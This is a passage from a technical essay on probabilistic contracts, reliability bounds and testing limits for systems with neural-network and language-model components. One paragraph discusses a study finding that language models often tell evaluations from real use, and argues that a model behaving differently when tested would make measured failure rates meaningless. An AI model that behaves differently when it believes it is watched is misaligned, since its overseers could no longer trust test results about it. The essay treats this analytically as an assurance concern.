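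The claim about the whole system fits better, because it helps explain how these errors became so damaging. On Ariane 5, the shutdown rule was reasonable for a single unit but disastrous when two units ran the same software. Engineers could see this only by considering both units, the main computer and the kinds of fault that could affect them together. On Mars Climate Orbiter, the lopsided solar array, the cancelled daily flips and an overstretched team of navigators all made the error in units more harmful or harder to find, and a contract between the thruster program and the navigators' software would not normally mention any of them. Engineers found Starliner's valve error when they reviewed whole phases of the flight, although a precise specification of the mapping might also have exposed it.

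These accidents are a biased sample, however. They probably became standard examples because one false assumption or broken guarantee explains so much of what happened. By contrast, the in-flight anomalies that Lutz and Mikulski studied mostly led engineers to add requirements for conditions that no contract had mentioned. Before the next flight, the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted reviewers to identify the implicit assumptions in all the flight software and check them against the equipment's limits. It also wanted engineers to simulate complete flights with as much real equipment as possible.

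## Guarantees that hold with a probability

A single bad run violates any of the contracts described so far. If a contract guarantees correct answers, a pedestrian detector breaks it whether it gets 970 or 999 photographs out of 1,000 right. The maker of such a detector can instead offer a *probabilistic contract*, whose guarantee holds with at least a stated probability. Engineers have long reasoned this way about hardware, for example when they gave Ariane 5 a standby inertial unit.

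### Attaching a probability to a contract

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, added probabilities to the theory of behaviour sets that Caillaud had helped to write the year before. They start with an ordinary contract (A, G) and attach a probability distribution to the histories of some of the quantities that the component does not control. A component satisfies the contract at level 0.9 if, with probability at least 0.9, those quantities follow a history under which the component cannot break the contract.

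A quantity without a probability distribution is assumed to take its worst-case value. Suppose a carmaker knows how often each temperature occurs but not how people will drive. If frost makes the speed sensor err by 3 m/s at just one driving speed, every frosty drive counts as a failure, because a driver might choose that speed. If frost occurs on 2 percent of drives and there are no other faults, the sensor satisfies its contract at level 0.98.

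The contract includes a probability distribution over the conditions in the environment, so a buyer can tell a supplier how often each condition occurs and ask for a component that works on 90 percent of runs. The distribution is an assumption, and if it is wrong, the 90 percent figure means little. Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay (2011), in *Probabilistic Contracts*, study two properties that buyers often ask about: reliability, the chance that a component keeps its guarantee throughout, and availability, the share of time that it does so. They show that a program can check satisfaction and refinement by solving standard verification problems.

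Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, put the probability inside the assumption and the guarantee. One of their examples requires a room's temperature to be comfortable with a probability above 80 percent at any time of day. That requirement is either true or false of the room, so a component either satisfies the contract or does not, and no probability level is attached to satisfying it. For linear systems with random disturbances, they turn the checks for consistency, compatibility and refinement into optimisation problems, and use conservative approximations where a probability has no exact formula.

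The probability in such a guarantee applies to each moment separately. If a room has an 80 percent chance of being comfortable in any given hour, and the hours are independent, it stays comfortable for all 24 hours on only about one day in 200.

Hampus and Nyberg start with a general theory of contracts for systems with inputs and outputs, and add probabilities that arise from hardware faults, communication delays, machine learning or human behaviour. Their theory allows continuous time and continuous quantities. It also lets engineers specify and prove that two quantities are independent, whereas Delahaye and Caillaud build independence into their rule for composition.

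### Two readings of the same guarantee

Suppose a company sells a pedestrian detector for night driving. Its contract assumes darkness and guarantees that the detector finds every pedestrian on the drive. In the company's test fleet, 10 percent of drives take place at night, and the detector finds every pedestrian on half of those night drives.

Out of 1,000 drives, the 900 by day satisfy the contract vacuously, and so do 50 of the 100 at night, though these satisfy it by actually working. The company can therefore claim 95 percent, which is P(A implies G), the probability that a drive doesn't break the contract. The probability that the detector works when it is dark, P(G given A), is 50 percent. The two figures are related by

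P(A implies G) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(G given A)).

P(A implies G) is never lower than P(G given A), and it approaches 100 percent as the assumption holds less often, however bad the component is. The company could raise its claim to 99.5 percent, without changing the detector, by testing it in a fleet that drives at night only 1 percent of the time.

Delahaye and Caillaud use P(A implies G), because they saturate the guarantee before measuring its probability. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool that combines proofs with tests of simulated vehicles, uses it too. Li and colleagues use neither figure, because their assumptions and guarantees are themselves statements about probabilities. If the environment's statistics meet the assumption, the system's statistics must meet the guarantee.

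A company that runs night buses needs P(G given A). So does an engineer who connects components, because proper connections are meant to make each assumption true. When A always holds, P(G given A) and P(A implies G) are equal, and both are 50 percent for the buses. P(A implies G) is still useful for measuring how often a component violates its contract in a particular system. If A holds on at least 99 percent of a system's runs and the component satisfies its contract on at least 98 percent of the same runs, then G holds on at least 97 percent.

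P(G given A) also has a weakness, because it is an average over the runs in which A holds. Suppose the company rewrites its contract to assume nothing about the light and, since its detector is perfect by day, guarantees success on 95 percent of drives. A rival's contract assumes darkness and guarantees success on 60 percent. The rewritten contract looks like a refinement of the rival's because it assumes less and has a higher probability, but a bus company that switched to it would see its success rate in the dark fall from 60 percent to 50. Delahaye and Caillaud's definition of refinement rules this out by requiring both contracts to use the same distribution for the quantities they share.

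A buyer can ask for separate figures for different conditions, so that an average doesn't hide the differences between them. Vin and colleagues do something similar with an automatic braking system that takes the median of three distance readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median is also accurate, whatever the camera's reading. The researchers prove this and use their tests for the remaining conditions.

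They then weight each rate by how often its conditions occur. If the radar's and laser's assumptions both held on 80 percent of drives, and the system kept its distance on all of those and on 95 percent of the others, the overall rate would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 95 = 99 percent. A buyer in a rainier country could use different weights, although the 95 percent might also change if the rain there were heavier.

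### When every part has to work

If two components each fail on 1 percent of runs, then at most 2 percent of runs have a failure, and fewer do if some failures coincide. The *sum bound* states this for any number of components: the probability that all of them work is at least 1 minus the sum of their failure probabilities. For two components that work with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the bound is p₁ + p₂ − 1, the rule that Vin and colleagues use for composition. The failures need not be independent, and a contract with a complete proof adds nothing to the sum.

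If the components fail independently, the probability that all of them work is the product of their individual probabilities of working. For two components, Delahaye and Caillaud's composition rule gives p₁ × p₂ as a lower bound, but it applies only if the two contracts don't attach probabilities to the same quantity. A speed sensor and a pedestrian camera could not both have contracts with statistics about the weather, though the weather affects both. If one component produces a quantity that another treats as random, the engineer has to drop the distribution from the second component's contract, which must then hold for every value the quantity could take.

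The *chain rule* is exact even when failures are related:

P(G₁ and G₂ and G₃) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ given G₁) × P(G₃ given G₁ and G₂).

Engineers can measure each component's success rate using only the runs in which the earlier components worked. If every rate is at least 99 percent, the probability that all n components work is at least 0.99^n, even if their failures are not independent.

Suppose the office block's assistant has to make 100 tool calls in a row, and the task fails if any call goes wrong. The table gives the probability that all 100 succeed.

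| Each call succeeds | Sum bound | Product, if independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 36.6% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

If each of 100 calls succeeds 99 percent of the time, the probability that all of them succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 99 percent, depending on how the failures coincide. At 99.9 percent per call, the range shrinks to between 90 and 99.9 percent, and the sum bound is almost equal to the product of the individual probabilities. The sum bound therefore works well for very reliable components, but a designer with less reliable ones has to find out how their failures are related.

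### When one part catches another's errors

When every part has to work, the whole succeeds more often if the parts fail together. If the 100 tool calls all fail on the same 1 percent of tasks, perhaps because the network is down, 99 percent of tasks succeed, compared with 37 percent if the failures are independent.

Coinciding failures are harmful when one component is there to catch another's errors. Suppose two checkers inspect the same work, each misses 1 percent of errors, and an error gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 1 error in 10,000 gets through. If they always miss the same errors, 1 in 100 gets through, and the second checker adds no protection. The table compares the two designs for components that each fail 1 percent of the time.

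| How the failures are related | System works if both must work | System works if one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 98% | 100% |
| They are independent | 98.01% | 99.99% |
| They always coincide | 99% | 99% |

Assuming that two components fail independently causes a small error when both must work, but a large one when either is enough. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two checkers' misses, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, lets through 0.109 percent of errors, about eleven times as many as independence would. A buyer who knows nothing about how the misses are related can safely assume only that the pair is at least as good as the better checker alone.

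The direction of errors matters as well as their timing. In the simulation by Vin and colleagues, a failing radar reports too large a distance and a failing laser too small a distance. If both fail behind a motorcycle in the rain, the camera's reading is usually in the middle, so the median is still accurate. If both reported too large a distance, the median would be wrong.

The ordinary composition rule does not account for redundancy, because the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂ requires both components to work. To account for it, an engineer has to write a contract for the pair, such as "every error is reported by at least one checker", and support it with evidence about how often both miss the same error.

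### Three layers around a language model

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply these rules to systems in which a language model plans and acts. Theirs is a position paper, which argues for a direction of research and reports no experiments. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone's rest. A language model turns the request into a plan, which then goes through three layers of checks:

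- The *user layer* compares the plan with the request, the rules and ethical limits before the robot looks at its surroundings. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- The *operational layer* uses sensor data to decide whether the robot is within its operational design domain. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dim corridor.
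- The *functional layer* controls movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps into its path, and limits the force of its arm.

Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, and layers report problems back up. For example, if someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, the functional layer reports the obstacle so that the model can make a new plan. Bensalem and colleagues call the system safe if all three guarantees hold. They assume rates of 95, 90 and 92 percent for the three layers, in order, and derive four figures for the whole system.

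| Figure | How they calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | the sum bound: 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 | 77% |
| B2 | B1 plus the rate at which each pair of layers fails together (2% for each of three pairs) | 83% |
| B3 | B2 minus the rate at which all three fail together (0.4%) | 82.6% |
| B4 | the chain rule, with 94% and 96% for the later layers once the earlier ones have worked | 85.7% |

B2 is an upper bound, although Bensalem and colleagues present it as a lower bound. It is higher than B3, which is exact. When all three layers fail in a run, the sum of the failure rates counts that run three times. Adding back the probability that both layers fail, for each of the three pairs, cancels all three counts, so B2 includes the run as safe. Adding back only two of the pairs gives a valid lower bound of 81 percent.

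B3 and B4 are both exact and should agree, but they differ because Bensalem and colleagues chose the inputs separately. If the user and operational layers fail together on 2 percent of runs, both work on 87 percent, so the operational layer's rate after the user layer has worked is 0.87 ÷ 0.95, or 91.6 percent, not 94 percent. Bensalem and colleagues call all these numbers illustrative and say that the bounds are targets for certification until researchers can estimate the rates properly.

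Their evidence for the individual rates also mixes up different probabilities. They support the user layer's 95 percent by citing tools that block over 90 percent of unsafe actions, but that is a rate among unsafe actions, and the bounds need a rate among all runs. If the model wrote unsafe plans 10 percent of the time and the layer blocked 90 percent of them, 1 percent of runs would go ahead with an unsafe plan. If an attacker made every plan unsafe, the figure would be 10 percent.

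The 1 percent figure assumes that the layer's misses are independent of the model's errors. That is doubtful if the same language model writes and checks the plan, because an instruction it misunderstands while planning may also mislead it while checking.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that when layers share a model, correlated failures make the bounds too pessimistic but still valid. This is right for the probability that all three guarantees hold, which is 78.7 percent assuming independence and 82.6 percent under B3. It does not apply to B3 and B4 themselves, because they are exact. It is also wrong wherever one layer is supposed to catch what another missed. For example, the operational layer considers the time of day and access restrictions, so it might stop a rest-period visit that the user layer had wrongly approved. If the layers failed independently, all three would fail on 0.04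 percent of runs (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08). Bensalem and colleagues assume 0.4 percent, ten times as high.

They also claim that three layers are the minimum, because the information needed for each check becomes available at a different time. A plan can be compared with the caregiver's wishes before the robot senses anything, the state of the ward is known only from sensor data, and a collision can be ruled out only while the robot moves. They require a check at each of these times, and argue that any design with fewer stages either leaves out a check or contains a hidden third stage.

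The point about timing is sound, since nobody can tell from the plan alone whether Room 15 is free this afternoon. But the provision for hidden stages makes the claim very hard to refute, because any two-part design that performs all three checks counts as a three-layer design with hidden stages. Bensalem and colleagues say they don't claim single-layer certification is logically impossible. Their stronger argument is for visible boundaries, which let an inspector measure each factor in the chain rule separately and find the layer that needs work.

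The calculation gives no reason to prefer three layers. Merging the operational and functional layers would change B4 to 0.95 × 0.902, which is still 85.7 percent. Adding a fourth layer whose guarantee held 95 percent of the time would reduce it to 81.4 percent, because one more guarantee would have to hold. Yet the residents would be safer if that layer were a nurse who watched the robot and could stop it. Some systems also need fewer layers. The office block's assistant only reads a number and answers a question, so it doesn't need a layer to control movement.

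## What testing can establish about a statistical guarantee

Bensalem and colleagues chose their three rates to illustrate the arithmetic. A company building such a robot would have to measure the rates, and a measured rate, unlike a proof, depends on the inputs the testers used. A pedestrian detector that was right on 970 out of 1,000 photographs may be right far less often in a city with six months of snow.

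ScenicProver, by Vin and colleagues, treats proofs and tests differently. Each of its checking methods takes a distribution of runs and a required level of confidence, and returns a lower bound on the probability that a run satisfies the contract. The method for proofs uses neither input and returns 100 percent if the proof is valid. The method for tests draws runs independently from the distribution and calculates a bound from the number that succeed. That bound applies only to that distribution. The runs come from a simulator, and the researchers leave the differences between simulated and real driving to future work.

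A contract backed by tests needs an assumption about how often each kind of input occurs, in addition to its ordinary assumptions. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose contracts for learned components whose assumptions can cover sensor quality, delay, the operational design domain and shifts in the distribution of inputs. They add that writing such a specification does not guarantee anything by itself.

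### A rare request that becomes common

Suppose the office block's assistant has a tool that reports how much water the building used between two dates. A bug makes the total wrong whenever the period crosses New Year. The tool's makers tested it on 100,000 requests like those that building managers usually type, 100 of which covered a period that crossed New Year. They accurately report a failure rate of 0.1 percent.

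The manager then installs a new planner, a language model that decides which tool calls to make. It answers questions about waste by comparing heating seasons, so 30 percent of its requests cover periods from autumn to spring. The tool now fails on 30 percent of requests, 300 times the reported rate. If a task needs ten calls that fail independently, the chance of at least one wrong total rises from 1 percent to 97 percent.

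Nobody changed the tool. Every request contains two valid dates in the right order, so a schema accepts them all, and the planner's contract may guarantee only valid dates. Comparing the allowed inputs on each side would therefore not expose this interaction failure. Repeating the makers' tests would not expose it either, because they would again give 0.1 percent.

The makers offered a rate because they had not worked out what the 100 failures had in common. If they had, they could have fixed the bug or written "both dates fall in the same year" into the contract as an ordinary assumption. Developers of neural networks often have a count of failures but no description of the inputs that cause them.

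### How much a shift can raise the failure rate

If a buyer knows roughly how the inputs in use differ from those in testing, two bounds limit how far the failure rate in use can rise above δ, the failure rate in testing.

By the *ratio bound*, if the failure rate in testing is at most δ and no input is more than M times as frequent in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most Mδ. The failure rate is the sum, over all inputs, of each input's frequency times the chance of failing on it. Each term grows by at most a factor of M from testing to use, so the sum does too.

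The *difference bound* uses the *total variation distance* η between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one set of inputs. The inputs on which the component fails are one such set, so their probability rises by at most η, and the failure rate in use is at most δ + η.

The table shows both bounds for a tool that failed on 0.1 percent of tests, assuming the mix of requests within each kind stays the same.

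| Change in the requests | M | η | Ratio bound | Difference bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind grows from 0.1% to 30% | 300 | 29.9% | 30% | 30% |
| One kind grows from 10% to 20% | 2 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.1% |
| A kind absent from the tests makes up 0.5% | no limit | 0.5% | none | 0.6% |

For the new planner, in the top row, both bounds equal the true failure rate because only requests that the tool gets wrong became more common. The ratio bound is much tighter when common requests become somewhat more common. Only the difference bound helps when a few requests are of a kind that nobody tested.

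To use either bound, a buyer has to estimate how far the distributions differ. The estimate is easy for requests that consist of two dates, because engineers can count the kinds. Free text is harder, since nearly every request is unique and a sample from testing may share no text with a sample from use. Someone has to sort the requests into kinds and assume that the failure rate within each kind is the same in testing and in use. If people had sorted the water requests by length or by floor of the building, they would have missed the kind that mattered.

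Bensalem and colleagues want contracts that behave like these bounds, so that a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee in proportion instead of voiding it. They think such contracts need a measure of distance between behaviours, and they know of none that suits the meanings of texts.

Neither bound is needed if testers measure a separate failure rate for each kind of request and weight each rate by how often the buyer makes that kind of request. Random sampling is a poor way to measure these rates. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 37 percent chance of containing none of a kind that occurs once in a thousand, so testers should include more of the rare kinds than would appear in normal use.

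### How other components change the inputs

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that a program is either right or wrong on a given input. Its failures look random only because the surrounding system supplies inputs irregularly. If other components make up much of that system, they partly determine the program's failure rate.

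An improvement to one component can shift the distribution of another component's inputs. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), which summarizes the problem as "changing anything changes everything." Suppose a model learns to compensate for a calibration error in an input signal. If the signal's owners correct the error without notice, the model's predictions get worse, even though the signal now meets its specification better.

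Feedback loops shift the distribution too, because a component's output affects its own later input. The tank sensor's maker might have added foam in one test reading out of a hundred, but in the basement foam is most common while the valve is open, when the controller most needs the reading. In a language model's scaffold, a wrong answer goes into the prompt for the next step, and every later prompt is then unlike any in the tests. Sculley's group also warned of loops between separate systems that affect each other only through the people who use both.

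An optimising component can make a rare error common without changing the inputs. Suppose the assistant asks a pricing tool for quotes from 1,000 suppliers and orders from the cheapest. In 0.1 percent of quotes, the tool misplaces the decimal point and gives a tenth of the true price. About 63 percent of orders will involve at least one such quote, which will almost certainly be the cheapest. The distribution of requests and the tool's error rate are the same as in the tests, but most orders are based on a wrong price. The contract therefore has to cover how the receiver picks among the answers.

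A failure rate measured in testing gives no protection against a hostile sender. An attacker who finds one request that fails can send it every time, which raises the failure rate to 100 percent, however low the measured rate was. A buyer who expects attackers needs a guarantee that holds for every allowed input, or another component that limits what attackers can send.

These shifts also limit how much work is saved by testing components separately. Vin and colleagues expect that only a changed component will need new evidence, which is right for proofs. But their rules for combining test results require all the results to share a single distribution of runs, and a changed component can alter that distribution. After installing the new planner, the office block's operators have to test the unchanged water tool again or show that the requests it receives are much the same as before.

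### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a record of past errors into a guarantee about the next answer. Suppose the office block replaces its tank sensor with a camera and a neural network that estimates the water level. A technician checks the estimate with a dipstick on 99 occasions and sorts the errors by size. The 90th smallest is 4 percentage points, so from then on the component reports its estimate plus or minus 4 points. The guarantee is that the next true level lies within the reported range with at least 90 percent probability.

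To prove this, we rank the next error, still unknown, together with the 99 known ones. If the 100 occasions are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the 90th smallest known error, which is 4.

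This argument assumes nothing about the network, so it works for any model, though a poor model gets a wide range. If the 90th error had been 60 points, the guarantee would still hold, but the controller could do little with it, as with the useless contracts described earlier.

Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable, although each card changes the odds for the next. But exchangeability still requires that the next occasion could just as well have been one of the 99. If the technician took her measurements on quiet mornings, when no water was flowing, the guarantee does not cover an afternoon when the tank is filling. It also fails if the controller uses the estimates to open the valve, because the estimates then affect later water levels and amounts of foam.

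The 90 percent is an average over all occasions, so if foam lies on the water 10 percent of the time, the range could be wrong every time there is foam and the guarantee would still hold. It is also an average over the possible sets of 99 measurements. For a particular set, the true share of correct ranges typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 points, and more measurements would reduce the difference.

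Statisticians have extended the method to data that are not exchangeable. Bensalem and colleagues consider these extensions suitable for estimating the conditional rates in their chain rule, but write that nobody has yet adapted them to agents with several layers of checks.

### How many tests a rate requires

If a component fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p) to the power n. When p equals 3/n, that chance is about 5 percent, and it is smaller for higher failure rates. Engineers who see no failures in n tests can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

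| Failure rate to establish | Tests without a failure | Time at one second per test | Time at one hour per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5 weeks | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years | 342,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Vin and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula that handles any number of failures. They also fix the number of tests in advance, because testers who stop as soon as the results look good will on average report a better rate than the true one. Some statistical methods allow continuous checking, but they give wider intervals.

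Confidence also falls as the number of components grows. If tests of two components are independent and each gives a bound with 95 percent confidence, ScenicProver multiplies the two figures to get 90 percent for the pair. For ten components, the result would be 60 percent. To have 95 percent confidence in all ten bounds, engineers would need about 99.5 percent for each, which raises the bound after n runs without a failure from 3/n to 5.3/n.

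The formula assumes independent tests. Bensalem and colleagues stress that the steps of one agent's run are not independent, because each step depends on the text that earlier steps produced. Suppose the assistant makes 3,000 tool calls without a failure over 30 tasks. If failures tend to affect a whole task or none of it, the evidence amounts to about 30 tests and supports a failure rate of at most 10 percent, not 0.1 percent. They also cite the random choice of words, since the same instruction can lead to different plans. That reason is weaker, because the runs are independent, however varied the plans, if a developer draws tasks at random and starts each run afresh with the same model. The developer then has to count runs instead of steps.

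### Rates too low to measure

Regulators want catastrophic failures of a civil aircraft's critical systems to occur less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show that this limit is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure from each critical system, and each aircraft has many of them.

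Establishing that rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made a similar calculation for a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

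Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking how confident an observer should be in a program after testing it. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees the program run for t hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50 percent chance of running for another 1,000 and a 10 percent chance of running for another year. A 1,000-hour test can convince an observer that the program will run for a million hours only if the observer more or less believed it before the test.

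Testing to the aviation target would still take too long if developers repaired each fault and extrapolated the improvement, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up early and each later repair removes a rarer one. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data in an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 percent of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08 percent with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns in a command and control system whose testers recorded 130 failures. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

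It is doubtful that redundant versions of a program fail independently. If three versions vote, and each fails once in 10,000 hours, independent failures would give a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli suppose that two versions in fact fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the engineers would believe the system was more than 300 times as reliable as it is. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions tested on a million inputs failed together far more often than independence predicts.

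Shared mistakes are only part of the explanation. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so versions written by teams with nothing in common will still fail together. For example, if 1 percent of inputs are hard and each of two programs fails on a random half of those and on no others, each fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. Both fail on about 0.25 percent, which is 100 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

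Slow systems are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing could show that a program meets the same target if it runs only once a month and testers can run it in a tenth of a second. An assistant that makes a few tool calls a day is closer to this case than to a flight controller that runs ten times a second. But the calculation leaves out the time needed to check each answer, which may take a person several minutes for a language model.

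Faster computers have since made long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on the debate after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, conclude that the doubt has moved to the testing equipment. Testers can run a billion simulated hours, but the result is weak evidence if the simulator sends unrealistic inputs, or if the program that checks the outputs shares a mistake with the program under test. They also reject the claim, which others had attributed to them, that there is a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how confident the buyer needs to be.

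### Why aviation assures software by process

DO-178, guidance that American and European bodies publish jointly, makes developers of airborne software follow a process instead of measuring a failure rate. Its drafters looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors and decided that "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* lists what the current edition covers, from planning and development through verification to quality assurance. In reply to a comment from Airbus, EASA explained that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" becomes a required level of confidence in the development process.

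Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 to requiring a very low failure rate, admitting that nobody can demonstrate it, and then certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. A good process is only weak evidence of a very low rate. If all n products of a process have succeeded, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 86 percent, and 99 percent takes 98 successes. Even this assumes someone checked whether each earlier product met its target, which few companies have done.

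Some people called their summary of DO-178 a caricature, and others argued that if nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, DO-178 is right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini answered in 2011 that anyone who prefers one process to another must think it leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability even if nobody writes down a number. They have a point, but it doesn't give a regulator a usable test. Scepticism about the numbers has also persisted. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses are often wrong when they find accidents to be as improbable as the rules require.

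Their 2011 article also defends process better than DO-178's supporters did. Careful specification, reviews and proofs are evidence that a program has no faults at all, and a program without faults has a failure rate of zero. Believing this can be reasonable for a short program with a precise specification, but not for a pedestrian detector that is wrong on 30 photographs in 1,000. Process therefore gives much less support to a learned component, and the argument has to rely more on a measured failure rate.

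Not every industry has followed aviation. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. The British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cite in 1993 did not let a plant's safety analysis assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed more safety had to add separate protection. About 30,000 simulated demands without a failure can show that software meets this limit. Designers who work this way require of each component only the reliability that testing can show. Requirements have since risen, and by 2011 the protection system for a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of one in a billion per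 demand, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

### Updates and recognised tests

An update replaces the component that the testers measured. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that only a long run without failures seems to give confidence in the repair. Bensalem and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, noting that if the supplier updates or replaces the model, the contract keeps its structure but developers have to measure every probability again. Bounds that took 30,000 tests take another 30,000 after each update. Developers who reach a model over the internet may not know that it has changed unless their agreement with the supplier specifies a version and requires notice of changes.

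After an update, developers can sometimes reuse part of the evidence about the old version by running both versions on the same inputs and counting how often their answers differ. If the old version failed at a rate of at most δ, and the versions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, the new one fails at a rate of at most δ + ε, because it can fail only where the old one did or where the two differ. If a detector was wrong on 3 percent of photographs and an update changes 2 percent of its answers, it is now wrong on at most 5 percent. Nobody has to judge which answers are right, but the check works poorly for language models, since two correct replies rarely have the same wording. It also can't show that a very low failure rate still holds unless the versions almost never differ.

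A language model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in the two, in which case its measured failure rate would apply only to tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and others from real use. When a random test was compared with a random record of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro had given the test the higher probability of being a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The experiment measured recognition, not changes in behaviour. But if a model could always tell the difference, every real input would differ from every test input in a way that could affect its answer. The ratio M would then have no limit, η would be 100 percent, and neither bound would guarantee anything about real use.

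## Contracts for neural networks that perceive

An ordinary contract for a network that finds pedestrians would have to specify which images contain one. A typical camera image has about two million pixels with three colour values each, so the contract would need a rule over about six million numbers. The rule would have to accept images of a person in a black coat at dusk and a person in a yellow raincoat at noon, which may share almost no pixel values. It would also have to reject an image of a life-size poster of a person at a bus stop, which may closely match an image of a real person. Nobody has such a rule, and if one existed, it could be used in place of the network.

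Zheng and colleagues point out that safety requirements concern objects, positions and change over time, such as the distance between a car and a person, not pixels. Researchers can therefore leave the image out of the contract by treating the camera and the network as one component that takes in the true state of the world and outputs an estimate of it. The contract limits how the estimate may differ from the truth, just as Scania's contract for its fuel gauge related the display to the fuel instead of the voltage. During testing, a simulator or a better instrument supplies the true state.

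The remaining decision is which differences to allow. Researchers have started from the network's measured errors, the system's safety requirement, or the acceptable probability of failure for the whole system.

### Perception contracts

The camera estimates the water level in the office block's tank, and the controller closes the valve when the estimate reaches 80. The tank overflows at 100. If the estimate is always within 15 points of the true level, the valve closes by the time the level is 95. If the estimate can be 25 points too low, it may be only 75 when the tank is full, so the valve would still be open.

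Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a limit a *perception contract*. It is a map M that gives, for each true state x, the set M(x) of estimates the network may report. With a limit of 15 points, M(50) contains every estimate from 35 to 65. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

1. *Conformance*: in every state and every condition that the contract covers, the real network's estimate lies in M(x).
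2. *Correctness*: the system stays safe even if an adversary replaces the network and picks any estimate in M(x) at each step.

Allowing a larger set of estimates makes it easier for a network to conform to the contract but harder to ensure that the system is correct. Every network conforms to a contract that allows any estimate, but the tank can then flood. A contract that allows only the true level keeps the tank safe, but no real network conforms to it. The contract's assumption A is that the state and the conditions lie in the covered ranges, and its guarantee G is that the estimate lies in M(x).

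Engineers cannot deduce that a network conforms to its contract, so the researchers estimate conformance from samples. They sample states and conditions, run the real perception code on each, and fit a curve through the outputs. They then fit a radius around the curve, which can vary with the state, so that a chosen share of the outputs falls inside. A second program computes every state the system could reach if the network produced any output the contract allows.

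If some of those states are unsafe, the algorithm discards the conditions in which the network made its largest errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups, and fits a new contract to what remains. It stops when it finds either a contract that keeps the system safe in the remaining conditions, or starting positions and conditions from which the system leaves the safe region.

### Landing by camera

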